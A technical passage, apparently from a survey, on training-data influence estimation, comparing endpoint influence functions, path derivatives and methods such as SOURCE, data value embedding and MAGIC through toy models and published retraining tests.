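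For the trace alone, one solution is enough if we accept some random error. Give each example an independent random sign $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$, and start the backward equation from $\sum_i\varepsilon_i g_i(T)$. The equation is linear, so its solution is $p_\varepsilon=\sum_i\varepsilon_i p_i$. Then

$$\frac1n\int_0^T p_\varepsilon(t)^\top\sum_j\varepsilon_j g_j(t)\,dt=\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\mathsf J_{ij}.$$

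The product $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ averages to zero when $i\neq j$ and equals 1 when $i=j$, so the expected value over the signs is $\operatorname{tr}\mathsf J$. To estimate the centred trace, we replace $\varepsilon_j$ in the integral with $\varepsilon_j-\bar\varepsilon$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average sign. Litman and Guo cite Hutchinson's 1990 paper on this kind of estimator, but for their optimiser rather than the self-influence matrix.

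The off-diagonal entries make this estimate noisy. For the three-number matrix, whose trace is 8.67, the four equally likely results are 0, 1.33, 12 and 21.33. They average to 8.67, but none is close to it. Averaging over $k$ independent sets of signs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt k$. The estimate is unbiased for the trace, but the trace may still be a biased estimate of the gap.

The forward equation also works with random signs. We reweight all the examples at once according to their signs and track the resulting change $v_\varepsilon$ during training. The memory this needs does not grow with the length of the run, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out for the forward calculation in general. At the end of training, $\varepsilon_i g_i(T)^\top v_\varepsilon(T)$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mathsf J_{ii}$ for every example $i$, and the sum of these estimates is an estimate of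 the trace. The individual estimates are usually too noisy to rank examples without many repetitions.

### Integrating over changes to the dataset

Another method accumulates influence along a path without following the course of training. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, start from a baseline dataset with the same inputs but different labels, and change the labels gradually into the real ones. Let $y_i(s)$ be the label of example $i$ at stage $s$, with the baseline at $s=0$ and the real label at $s=1$, and let $w(s)$ be the weights that minimise the training loss at that stage. The contribution of example $i$ to the change in the loss on a query $q$ is

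$$I_i=-\frac1n\int_0^1 g_q(s)^\top H(s)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell(w(s),z_i(s))}{\partial w\,\partial y_i}\,\frac{dy_i}{ds}\,ds.$$

Each stage uses the classical inverse-Hessian formula at a different minimum, so every point on this path is a fully trained model. The contributions along this path add up exactly to the difference in query loss between the model trained on the real labels and the one trained on the baseline. The path derivative, by contrast, passes through the partly trained models of a single run.

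The result depends on the baseline. In the three-number model with the value 9 as the query, if the baseline labels are all 5, the trained model's prediction, the output stays at 5 along the whole path. The labels 2, 4 and 9 contribute $4$, $4/3$ and $-16/3$, the entries in the bottom row of the self-influence matrix with their signs reversed. Yang and colleagues prove that for squared error this baseline always gives the classical influence function. If the baseline labels are all 0, the output rises from 0 to 5, and the contributions are $-4.33$, $-8.67$ and $-19.5$. The label 2 now counts as helping to predict 9, because it helped raise the output from zero.

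For each query, Yang and colleagues train the model for a few epochs to do worse on that query, then use its predictions as the baseline's labels. Retraining to a minimum at each stage would take too much computation, so they approximate each new minimum with a short update of the previous weights. They tested how well the scores ranked the losses of models retrained on random subsets of the data. In a linear regression with noisy labels, the rank correlation was 0.74, against 0.63 for influence functions. With little label noise, the two methods were almost equal. For a network trained on 5,000 images of digits, both correlations were low, at 0.16 for their method and 0.10 for influence functions.

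Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a training point that the model fits perfectly and whose removal leaves the model unchanged. They find it counterintuitive that leave-one-out gives this point no influence on a nearby test point, since the point and its neighbours together support the prediction there. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit for a prediction among the training points, but zero is the right answer for the generalisation gap, because a model that would have predicted the point's label without training on it has not memorised it.

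## When the final weights do not tell the story

Litman and Guo write that classical influence functions "lose the path". The endpoint formula ignores the course of training, but how much this matters depends on the run. The table lists six conditions common in deep learning and how each affects the two estimates that avoid retraining. The two-run displacement is exact under all six because it includes the second run.

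| Condition | Endpoint formula | Path derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops early | Assumes a finished run, so size and sign can be wrong | Correct to first order |
| Some directions are flat | Undefined, or set by the damping | Correct to first order |
| Curvature is negative on the way | Ignores it | Includes it, and can become very large |
| The loss has several minima | Describes only the minimum reached | The same, once training has converged |
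| The kernel changes | Correct to first order if training converges | Correct to first order |
| Examples are used at different times | Same score for every copy | Separate score for each use |

### When training erases its own history

If the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction from time $t$ onward, a small change to the weights at time $t$ shrinks to at most $e^{-\mu(T-t)}$ times its size by the end of training at time $T$. With $\mu=1$, at most about 1% remains after 4.6 units of time. Only changes made late in training then matter, and by that stage the gradients and the Hessian are already close to their final values, as the endpoint formula assumes. Ignoring the earlier path therefore does little harm.

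Each training step of size $\eta$ multiplies a difference in the weights along a direction of curvature $\kappa$ by $1-\eta\kappa$. If $\eta\kappa=0.01$, 37% of the difference remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. This matters for large language models, which often see each example only once. If one copy of a text appears 1,000 steps before the end of training and another in the last step, the first has almost no effect along this direction and the second has its full effect. Along a flat direction, both keep their full effect. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* points out that the endpoint formula gives both copies the same score.

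The same paper explains the shrinkage by approximating the Hessian with products of gradients. Under this approximation, each later example reduces the effect of earlier examples with similar gradients. A text about quantum computing, for example, keeps its effect only if few similar texts follow. But early examples do not always lose their effect. In a language model with 410 million weights, the estimated influence of a training batch was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually. Choosing data carefully in only the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement of doing so throughout.

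TracIn, another attribution method, sums products of gradients at saved checkpoints and leaves out the factors $1-\eta\kappa$. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) object in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the score then doesn't depend on the order of the training steps, although an early change alters every later step.

### Flat directions and negative curvature

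With early stopping, the endpoint formula gave the wrong sign for the value 2 in the three-number model. The formula also fails when an example's gradient has a component along a flat direction. The example's effect can then keep growing with training time, but the formula is either undefined or gives a value that depends on the damping.

In linear regression with squared error, flat directions do not cause this problem, because every example's gradient lies in directions that have curvature. However, removing an example can create a new flat direction. In the earlier model with a separate weight for each input, training never updates the removed example's weight. That weight keeps its initial value, which cannot be recovered from the final weights of the original run.

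Negative curvature makes differences grow, and if it persists at the end of training, it also causes a numerical problem for the endpoint formula. In the image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about $-5$, while the regularisation was of the order of 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make every eigenvalue positive, but it would then be much larger than most of the eigenvalues, which are close to zero in such networks. Schioppa and colleagues recommend keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and holding the weights fixed in all other directions. This makes the calculation stable, but a retrained model can still move in those other directions.

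### A changing kernel can be harmless

Litman and Guo stress that their integral stays exact when the kernel changes, but the classical endpoint formula can also be correct in that case. In the earlier model with output $w^x$, the kernel quadruples during training, yet for a small label change the endpoint formula gives the same correct answer as the path derivative.

The endpoint formula works here because the final weight depends only on where the minimum is, and the curvature there can be used to estimate how the minimum moves. The formula is inaccurate for a large change. Raising the label from 4 to 9 moves $w$ by 1, but the formula predicts 1.25.

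### One label that decides between two minima

A model with a single weight shows how much more can go wrong when there are several minima. Let the loss for label $y$ be

$$\ell(w,y)=\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2-yw.$$

For $y=0$ the loss has equal minima at $-1$ and $1$. A positive label lowers the right-hand one and a negative label lowers the left-hand one. Nine of the ten training labels are $-0.1$ and one is $+1$, so their average is 0.01. From $w=0$, gradient flow follows

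$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w-w^3+0.01.$$

The weight increases to 1.005. Removing the tenth label makes the average $-0.1$, and training from the same start then ends at $-1.047$. Removal therefore shifts the final weight by $-2.05$ and raises the loss on the removed example from $-1.00$ to 1.05.

For the path derivative we keep the total weight fixed, so that the average label becomes $0.01-0.11\lambda$. The forward equation is then

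$$\frac{dv}{dt}=(1-3w^2)\,v-0.11,\qquad v(0)=0.$$

The endpoint formula replaces the solution with $-0.11/(3w^2-1)$, evaluated at the current weight. The table compares both estimates with the actual difference between the two runs.

| Time $T$ | Weight, full data | Endpoint formula | Path derivative | Two-run displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.11 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.11 | −0.70 | −0.63 |
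| 4 | 0.475 | 0.34 | −4.11 | −1.51 |
| 6 | 0.976 | −0.059 | −0.67 | −2.02 |
| 10 | 1.005 | −0.054 | −0.054 | −2.05 |

Below $w=0.577$ the curvature is negative, and the endpoint formula has the wrong sign. The path derivative is accurate at first, because both runs are still near zero, where the differential equation is almost linear. It is about $-4.2$ as $w$ passes 0.5, and reaches its largest magnitude, $-4.3$, shortly afterwards. The curvature then turns positive and shrinks the path derivative until it settles at the endpoint formula's value, $-0.054$, so only the second run shows that the model has switched minima.

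The endpoint formula correctly gives the rate at which the old minimum moves, but we want the effect of retraining, which Schioppa and colleagues stress may not lead to that minimum. In our example, the loss without the tenth label still has a minimum near the old one, at 0.946. The shift from 1.005 to this minimum is $-0.059$, close to the formula's estimate of $-0.054$. If we removed the label and continued training from 1.005, as Koh and Liang did in their test on a neural network, the weight would move to 0.946 and the formula would look accurate.

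The switch happens at $\lambda=1/11$, where the average label is zero. Reducing the tenth example's weight by less than 9.1% leaves the model near 1, and reducing it by more sends it towards $-1$. At $T=10$ the final weight still varies smoothly with $\lambda$, so Litman and Guo's formula for the difference between the derivative and full removal still applies. But the final weight falls from about 0.98 to $-0.98$ while $\lambda$ changes by only 0.005. To find this drop, we would have to retrain with values of $\lambda$ on both sides of it.

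Litman and Guo write in an appendix that the derivative computed by a backward solve "gives the same information without retraining" as the displacement. For the tenth label, however, the derivative is $-0.054$ and the displacement is $-2.05$. A changing kernel cannot explain the difference, because the output is $w$ itself and the kernel is always 1. The loss is not a convex function of the output, although Litman and Guo assume that it is, but neither the displacement formula nor the path derivative needs that assumption.

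"Losing the path" therefore refers both to ignoring the history of the run and to treating the removal of a whole example as an infinitesimal change. The path derivative corrects only the first error. The second also occurs when there is no training history, as with high-leverage examples in linear regression.

The second fault can dominate the average that matters for generalisation. Removing an example raises its own loss by 0.21 on average over the ten examples, and almost all of this comes from the label of $+1$. The first-order estimates of the same increase average 0.006.

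### Influence that changes sign during training

If influence depends on the path, we can ask when during training an example has its effect. One way to measure this is to leave the example out from the start and track the difference in loss as training continues. The table above does this for the weight. Another way is to leave the example out only for a short period. For this, the integrand of the path derivative, $\frac1n p_i(t)^\top g_j(t)$, gives each moment's contribution to the final effect.

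*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tracks how influence changes during training in a small network with two linear layers. The training set contains eight animals and plants, each with a list of 15 features. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. While it is learning what animals have in common, training on the dog helps it predict the sparrow's features. Later, when it has to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog makes those predictions worse. The dog's influence on the sparrow therefore changes sign, and it peaks when the network begins to learn a new distinction.

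Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern. This is weaker evidence than an independent check would be, because Lee and colleagues tuned their estimator to match the retraining results as closely as possible. However, they also derived the pattern from the equations for this kind of network. In another experiment, they left out the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. This harmed the learning of the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. They measured the loss only during those 100 epochs, so we don't know how much of the effect lasted.

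Their explanation treats training as if it sampled weights from a probability distribution that can have two separate regions, or phases. The influence of one example on another is then, up to sign, the covariance of their losses. If the first phase has probability $\pi$, switching between phases contributes

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,1}-\mu_{i,2})(\mu_{j,1}-\mu_{j,2})$$

to the covariance, where $\mu_{i,1}$ and $\mu_{i,2}$ are the average losses on example $i$ in the two phases. This is largest when both phases are equally likely. In the two-minimum model, the loss on the label $+1$ differs by about 2 between the minima, so its covariance with itself gains $\frac14\times2\times2=1$ at an even split. This makes it easy to see why influence might peak during a transition. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet connected this idealised learner to the way gradient descent trains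 a network.

They also found sign changes in a small language model. Very early in training, learning opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but soon afterwards each made the other harder to learn. The researchers also gave repeated word sequences more weight at different stages of training. This sped up the formation of the circuit that continues such sequences, much more so when they added the weight as the circuit began to form than when they added it earlier.

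Lee and colleagues warn that when a score adds up an example's effects over the whole training run, opposite effects from different stages can cancel. An example could score near zero even though it mattered a great deal at several points. This is a drawback for explaining how a model developed, but the net effect is the right quantity for the generalisation gap.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scores an example by how much its gradient step reduces the squared distance to the weights the run eventually reached. In 18 training configurations of the Pythia language models, gradient steps on literary texts pointed more strongly towards the final weights early in training, and those on scientific and technical texts did so later. In the model studied most closely, the share of examples whose steps pointed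 away from the final weights was at most about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps and rose to 8–10% near the end.

To save computation, the method treats all examples between two checkpoints as if the model had seen them at the earlier one. In the smallest model, the correlation between the approximate scores and exact ones was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late, so the early results are less certain. The scores also assume plain gradient steps, which these models did not use. They do not estimate the effect of removing an example, because a step on that example can point towards the final weights even if the run would have reached them without it.

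In the two-minimum model, such a score can change sign twice for the same label. As $w$ rises during training, the examples labelled $-0.1$ push it left until it passes 0.10, right between 0.10 and 0.95, and left again after that. Once the example labelled $+1$ has brought $w$ past 0.10, the other nine also push it towards a minimum that it would not have reached with those nine alone.

### Runs that a tiny change redirects

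The two-minimum model starts close to the boundary between two outcomes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that image classifiers do something similar. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches with the same random choices. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A rise in the loss along this line, called a barrier, means the networks ended up in different basins.

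Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same change made 0.5% of the way through had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes of about a tenth of the network's initial scale produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks did not remove the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable but did not eliminate the effect.

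Some of these changes pointed along the gradient of a batch, so they were much like one extra training step. Removing an example that the network uses in its first few steps is a change of the same kind, so it could probably redirect the run too, although Kwok and colleagues did not test this. They also found that the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially during training, although a simple linearised model predicts that it would.

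Language models can be sensitive to tiny changes in their weights much later in training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and changed its weights at various points by a relative amount of about 0.00001. When they made the change at step 2,000 and trained the changed and unchanged models for 200 more steps on identical batches, the two models' most likely next words differed in 35.7% of cases, although their validation losses were almost the same. A change at step 4,000 had little effect. The timing of the sensitive period varied with the random seed, and the effect was smaller in a model with 1.5 billion weights, where about 2.3% of predictions changed.

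These results are compatible with Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls quickly. A barrier measures whether two networks lie in different basins, and networks in the same basin can still disagree on individual examples. The two studies also used different optimisers. Kwok and colleagues mostly used plain stochastic gradient descent and found Adam less stable, while Liu and colleagues used an optimiser from the Adam family.

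In the language-model experiment, making the change to the weights a hundred times larger barely altered how far apart the runs ended up. A derivative would predict a hundredfold increase, so it is a poor guide to the effect of such changes once the runs have separated. Changing the optimiser's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights. Two models with identical weights can therefore develop differently, so an influence estimate that uses derivatives along the training path has to track these averages as well as the weights.

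Large training steps can make the outcome even less predictable. In gradient flow, the boundary in the two-minimum model is a single point. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) maps the outcomes of a small image classifier for different starting weights and finds fractal boundaries, with good solutions, poor solutions and failed runs finely interleaved. Near such a boundary, we could not predict which outcome a small change leads to, even with a very accurate derivative.

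The exact identity for the expected gap still holds because it averages over random seeds, but this randomness affects how many runs we need to estimate that average. *f-INE* (2025) gives the example of two harmful data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Their average effects are equal, but a single retraining will usually show no effect from removing the second.

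The same thing happens in the two-minimum model when the starting weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Removing the label of $+1$ changes which minimum training reaches only if the start lies between $-0.010$ and 0.101, which happens 4.4% of the time. These starts account for $-0.091$ of the average displacement of $-0.144$. The endpoint formula averages $-0.055$. At $T=10$ the path derivative averages $-0.143$ over all starts, which is almost right. But nearly all of its advantage over the endpoint formula comes from starts within 0.0005 of the boundary at $-0.010$, where the derivative is very large. Fewer than one start in 2,000 is that close, so an average over a hundred runs would probably miss them all.

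## How well the calculations predict retraining in real networks

In the small models, we could work out the effect of every removal by hand. For a real network, the only full check on an influence estimate is to retrain the network without the removed data. In published tests, the agreement between estimates and retraining ranges from almost perfect to none. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers removed, how they retrained and what they measured.

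### How a retraining test works

To test the predictions, researchers take a trained network, a query (usually a test example) and a list of removals, each of which is one training example or a random subset. For each removal, they retrain the network without those examples, often with several random seeds, and average the query's loss over the seeds. They compare these averages with the predictions. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores.

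The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and observed results across the subsets, averaged over queries. Like other correlations, it ignores errors of overall scale. In their 2024 paper, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random subsets per task and trained between 5 and 100 networks on each, so a single task could take up to 10,000 training runs. In a second test, they removed the top-ranked training examples for a correctly classified query and checked whether the retrained network misclassified the query.

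Averaging over seeds matters because changing the seed often changes the query's loss much more than removing one example among thousands. Suppose the standard deviation of the loss across seeds is 20 times that of the effects of single examples. Even a perfect predictor of the average effects will then correlate only weakly with the changes we observe. If we remove $k$ examples at a time from a large training set, retrain $R$ networks for each removal, and the effects add up, the highest correlation we can expect is $\sqrt{kR/(kR+400)}$.

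| Networks per removal | Remove 1 example | Remove 100 | Remove 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing a hundred times as many examples helps as much as training a hundred times as many networks, so most recent tests use subsets. If the effects add up exactly, these tests also measure accuracy on single examples, because the correlation between two sums over random subsets equals the correlation between their individual terms. But the effects don't always add up, as in the earlier example of photographs stored twice.

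Another way to deal with the noise is to remove it, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do in *MAGIC*. They split the expected squared error of a prediction into the squared distance between the prediction and the average result over seeds, plus the variance between seeds. No prediction based only on the data can reduce that variance, so they fix the starting weights and the order of the batches, and only the data differ between the original run and the retraining. The test then concerns one particular model, but we can still average the predictions over several seeds if we want the expected effect.

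### Why endpoint estimates miss in neural networks

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a small network, but they retrained it from its final weights. Later researchers retrained from the beginning and often found poor agreement. In 2022, Bae and colleagues traced the discrepancy to five sources.

| Source | What causes the difference |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula describes retraining from the final weights, while the test retrains from the start |
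| Proximity | Damping adds a penalty for moving away from the final weights |
| Non-convergence | Retraining to a minimum also completes unfinished training |
| Linearisation | The formula extends a derivative to full removal |
| Solver | An iterative method only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

They measured the five parts of the discrepancy in regression, classification, image reconstruction and language modelling. The first three accounted for most of it in every task. For most networks, the last two were at most a tenth the size of the others. They concluded that the usual algorithms compute their target fairly accurately, but that this target differs from the effect of retraining.

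They named this target the proximal Bregman response function. For half the squared error, it is the set of weights that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_j\tfrac12\big(f(w,x_j)-f(w_T,x_j)\big)^2-\frac1n\ell(w,z_i)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_T\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the outputs close to those of the original model, the second removes example $i$, and the third is the penalty from damping. Without the second term, the original weights $w_T$ are already a minimum, even if training stopped early.

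The three-number model with values 2, 4 and 9 shows how far apart the possible targets can be. Suppose we stop training when the output is 2.5 and then remove the value 2. With no damping, the new target gives an output of 2.75, and the endpoint formula's estimate is close, at 2.67. Retraining from zero for the same time gives 3.25. Continuing from 2.5 to convergence gives 6.5, but most of that increase isn't due to the removal, since the output would have risen to 5 anyway.

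Bae and colleagues argue that their target is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples, and that ignoring the effect of extra training is an advantage. This is reasonable for explaining a finished model, but the generalisation gap depends on retraining from the original starting point for the same length of time. Agreement with their target is therefore not evidence that the estimates average to the gap.

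Schioppa and colleagues found in 2023 that even with a warm start, where training continues from the final weights, the influence function predicted the effect of reweighting a training example for only a limited number of steps. Its accuracy then declined, even with all randomness removed, because the weights trained with and without the change kept moving apart. The researchers confirmed this with a language model and an image classifier. They still found the formula useful, because a few extra training steps on influential examples could correct a model's wrong prediction.

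### A controlled test on language models

Tests on large language models have rarely used retraining because each run takes so much compute. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that needs far fewer runs. They removed every training sentence that contained a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, with the same starting weights but a different order of examples. If the first model got a query right and the second got it wrong, the removed sentences were probably responsible. The researchers then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for such queries.

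The models used the GPT-2 small or medium architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The linguistic part covered four constructions: reflexive pronouns, where the model has to prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself"; words that normally need a negation, such as "anymore"; sentences like "there are few cars"; and certain questions beginning with "which". For the "anymore" group, the largest model chose the right sentence in 86% of pairs, and filtering reduced this by 32 percentage points, almost to chance. With training sets of 1.3 billion tokens or more, filtering brought accuracy to about chance or below for every construction except "there are".

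Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers took statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and removed the sentences that mentioned both names. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. The model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia knew 20.5% of the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in its training data. Filtering lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. The full model knew 261 facts that the filtered model did not.

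The researchers compared three approximations of the inverse Hessian, all using compressed gradients. GradSim leaves the Hessian out and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates curvature from the correlations between gradients. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer by a product of two much smaller matrices. The researchers used each method to score a sample of about five million sentences. The correct and incorrect sentences in a pair differ only in the property, so they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one.

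| Property | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences with the property, at best |
|---|---|
| "There are" sentences | 86% |
| "Which" questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout. BM25, a plain word-matching search, found reflexive pronouns perfectly and equalled the best influence method on "which" questions, but did worse on everything else.

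A top-ranked sentence without the property may still be useful to the model. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", and most of the top-ranked sentences without the property contained partial evidence of this kind. For Wikipedia facts, K-FAC's top ten contained both names in 19% of cases and only one in 66%. Some of these hits probably come from the scoring method. The researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Of the top-ranked texts, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date.

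The results show that influence functions usually find relevant text, but not how accurately they predict a change in loss. Sindlinger and colleagues removed whole groups of sentences and checked whether members of a group ranked near the top by influence. Even a perfect leave-one-out ranking might not put them there if the model could have learned the property from any of thousands of similar sentences. The researchers used one seed for each model. They did not test methods that follow the training run, because these are hard to apply to many queries.

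### Following the run in a few segments

The first methods to follow the training run were TracIn and a 2019 method by Hara and colleagues. TracIn needs only a few saved checkpoints, but it leaves out how later steps change an example's effect. Hara and colleagues included those changes, which required storing the weights at every step. For 10,000 steps at four bytes per weight, that takes 12 gigabytes for a network with 300,000 weights, about the largest they used, and 4.8 terabytes for one with 120 million. For larger networks, they considered going back through only the last pass over the data.

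SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a few checkpoints. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training run into $L$ segments, for example early, middle and late.
2. Average the Hessian and the example's gradient over the checkpoints in each segment $\ell$, giving $\bar H_\ell$ and $\bar g_\ell$. Let $\tau_\ell$ be the number of steps in the segment times the average step size.
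3. Calculate how much reducing the example's weight during the segment changes the weights by the end of it, as if the curvature and gradient were constant.
4. Carry this change forward through the later segments and add up the results.

For three segments, the estimate is

$$v_i\approx\frac1n\Big(e^{-\tau_3\bar H_3}e^{-\tau_2\bar H_2}r_1+e^{-\tau_3\bar H_3}r_2+r_3\Big),\qquad r_\ell=\bar H_\ell^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\tau_\ell\bar H_\ell}\big)\bar g_\ell.$$

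Each $r_\ell$ is the classical formula corrected for a limited training time, and the exponentials describe how later training shrinks the change. In a hypothetical case with one weight and two segments, each with $\tau=2$, the curvature falls from 1 in the first segment to 0.1 in the second, and the example's gradient falls from 1 to 0.2. Before dividing by $n$, the first segment contributes 0.86, of which 0.71 remains after the second, and the second adds 0.36, for a total of 1.07. The endpoint formula uses only the final values and gives $0.2/0.1=2$, almost twice as much.

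SOURCE's averages leave out much of the detail of training. The method treats gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, although each step starts where the previous one ended. It also approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC, a variant of K-FAC. This approximation has no negative eigenvalues, which keeps the calculation from growing without bound but also prevents SOURCE from representing differences that grow through negative curvature.

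Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE with six checkpoints and three segments, on networks with 560,000 to 120 million weights. It takes six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation, or three times as much if we average the weights in each segment first. When they retrained on random halves of the data, SOURCE's predictions had a higher rank correlation with the results than those of TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, which compares random projections of gradients. The one exception was an image task in which they averaged every method's scores over ten networks.

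SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the endpoint influence formula has least justification. In one experiment, networks were trained on partly corrupted data for only three passes. Endpoint influence functions did worse than TracIn there, although they had done better on networks close to convergence, and SOURCE did better than both. In another experiment, a network was trained on images from several sources and then on images from a new one, and the task was to predict the effect of removing data from the first stage. SOURCE can carry that effect through the second stage, whereas the endpoint formula cannot represent the two stages.

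When Bae and colleagues removed a single example instead of a subset, the correlations fell sharply for every method. The table of best possible correlations shows that noise alone could cause such a drop, so we cannot judge from this result how accurate SOURCE is for single examples.

### Starting from the step where the example was used

Data value embedding, which Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2024 in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, gives every use of an example its own score. Like Hara and colleagues' method, it starts with the change of $\eta_tg_{t,i}/b$ from leaving example $i$ out at step $t$ and multiplies it by $I-\eta H$ for each later step. Doing this separately for every example would take far too long, so the method goes backwards once and keeps a running summary $W_t$ of the later steps:

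$$u_{t,i}=\eta_t(I-W_t)\,g_{t,i},\qquad W_{t-1}=W_t+\frac1b\sum_{j\in B_t}u_{t,j}\,g_{t,j}^\top.$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, and $W$ is zero at the last step. The vector $u_{t,i}$ is the embedding, and dividing it by $b$ gives an estimate of the change in the final weights from leaving out that one use of the example. Multiplying this estimate by a query's gradient gives the estimated change in the query's loss. Once we have stored the embeddings, each new query needs only one gradient and some products.

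As an example of the recursion, suppose a network with one weight is trained with a step size of 0.1 and one example per batch, and the gradients in the last three steps are 3, 2 and 1. At the last step, $W=0$ and the embedding is 0.1. At the step before it, $W$ is 0.1 and the embedding is $0.1\times0.9\times2=0.18$. At the first of the three steps, $W$ is $0.1+0.18\times2=0.46$ and the embedding is $0.1\times0.54\times3=0.162$. The later two steps have removed almost half of that example's initial effect of 0.3.

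The method approximates the Hessian with products of gradients, which can be far from the true curvature. At the minimum of the three-number model, for instance, the average squared gradient is 8.67, while the curvature is 1. If the network fits every example exactly, the gradients are zero, so the approximation contains no curvature.

Computing time is proportional to the number of steps. Memory is the harder problem, because $W$ has as many entries as the Hessian. In large models, random projection reduces each gradient to a much shorter vector. With 1,000 numbers per gradient, $W$ has a million entries. The embeddings for a million uses of examples then take 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

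Deng and colleagues tested this method on the single-step removals described earlier, leaving out one example at a time. They reused the batches for the remaining steps and measured the loss on a validation example. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for three more networks trained with AdamW.

| Network | Learning rate | Formula for plain steps | Formula for AdamW |
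|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser roughly doubled the correlation for both language models. For digit images, most of the remaining error came from the linear estimate of the change in weights. For examples used just before the end of training, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at every learning rate.

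Deng and colleagues also derived an error measure that needs no retraining. For networks trained on digits, its rank correlation with the actual size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. The measure could help researchers decide which scores to trust, but it does not correct them.

### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC avoids both the averages in SOURCE and the approximate Hessian in data value embedding. It computes the exact derivative with respect to the example weights. In addition to the network's weights, Ilyas and Engstrom track everything else the optimiser carries from one step to the next, such as AdamW's running averages. The method is a step-by-step version of the backward equation:

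1. Train the network, then compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state.
2. Go back one step and recover the earlier state and its batch.
3. Calculate how a small change in each example's weight at that step would affect the query's final loss, and add the result to that example's total.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier state, and repeat until the start of training.

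Storing every state would take too much memory, so MAGIC keeps a small number and reruns parts of training to recover the others. The number of states it must hold at once grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In practice, one query takes three to five times as long as training the network. For a small image classifier, that was 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, their running times stay roughly constant as the number of queries grows, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every query.

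Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. For the image classifier, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, by training a small number of additional weights. The correlation for this model was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also close in size to the actual losses. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

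These results depend on training that responds smoothly to changes in the example weights. Many standard training procedures do not, and fixing this can take some work. Ilyas and Engstrom use a simple workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The method then can't account for the data used in those first steps, when a small change may alter the rest of training.

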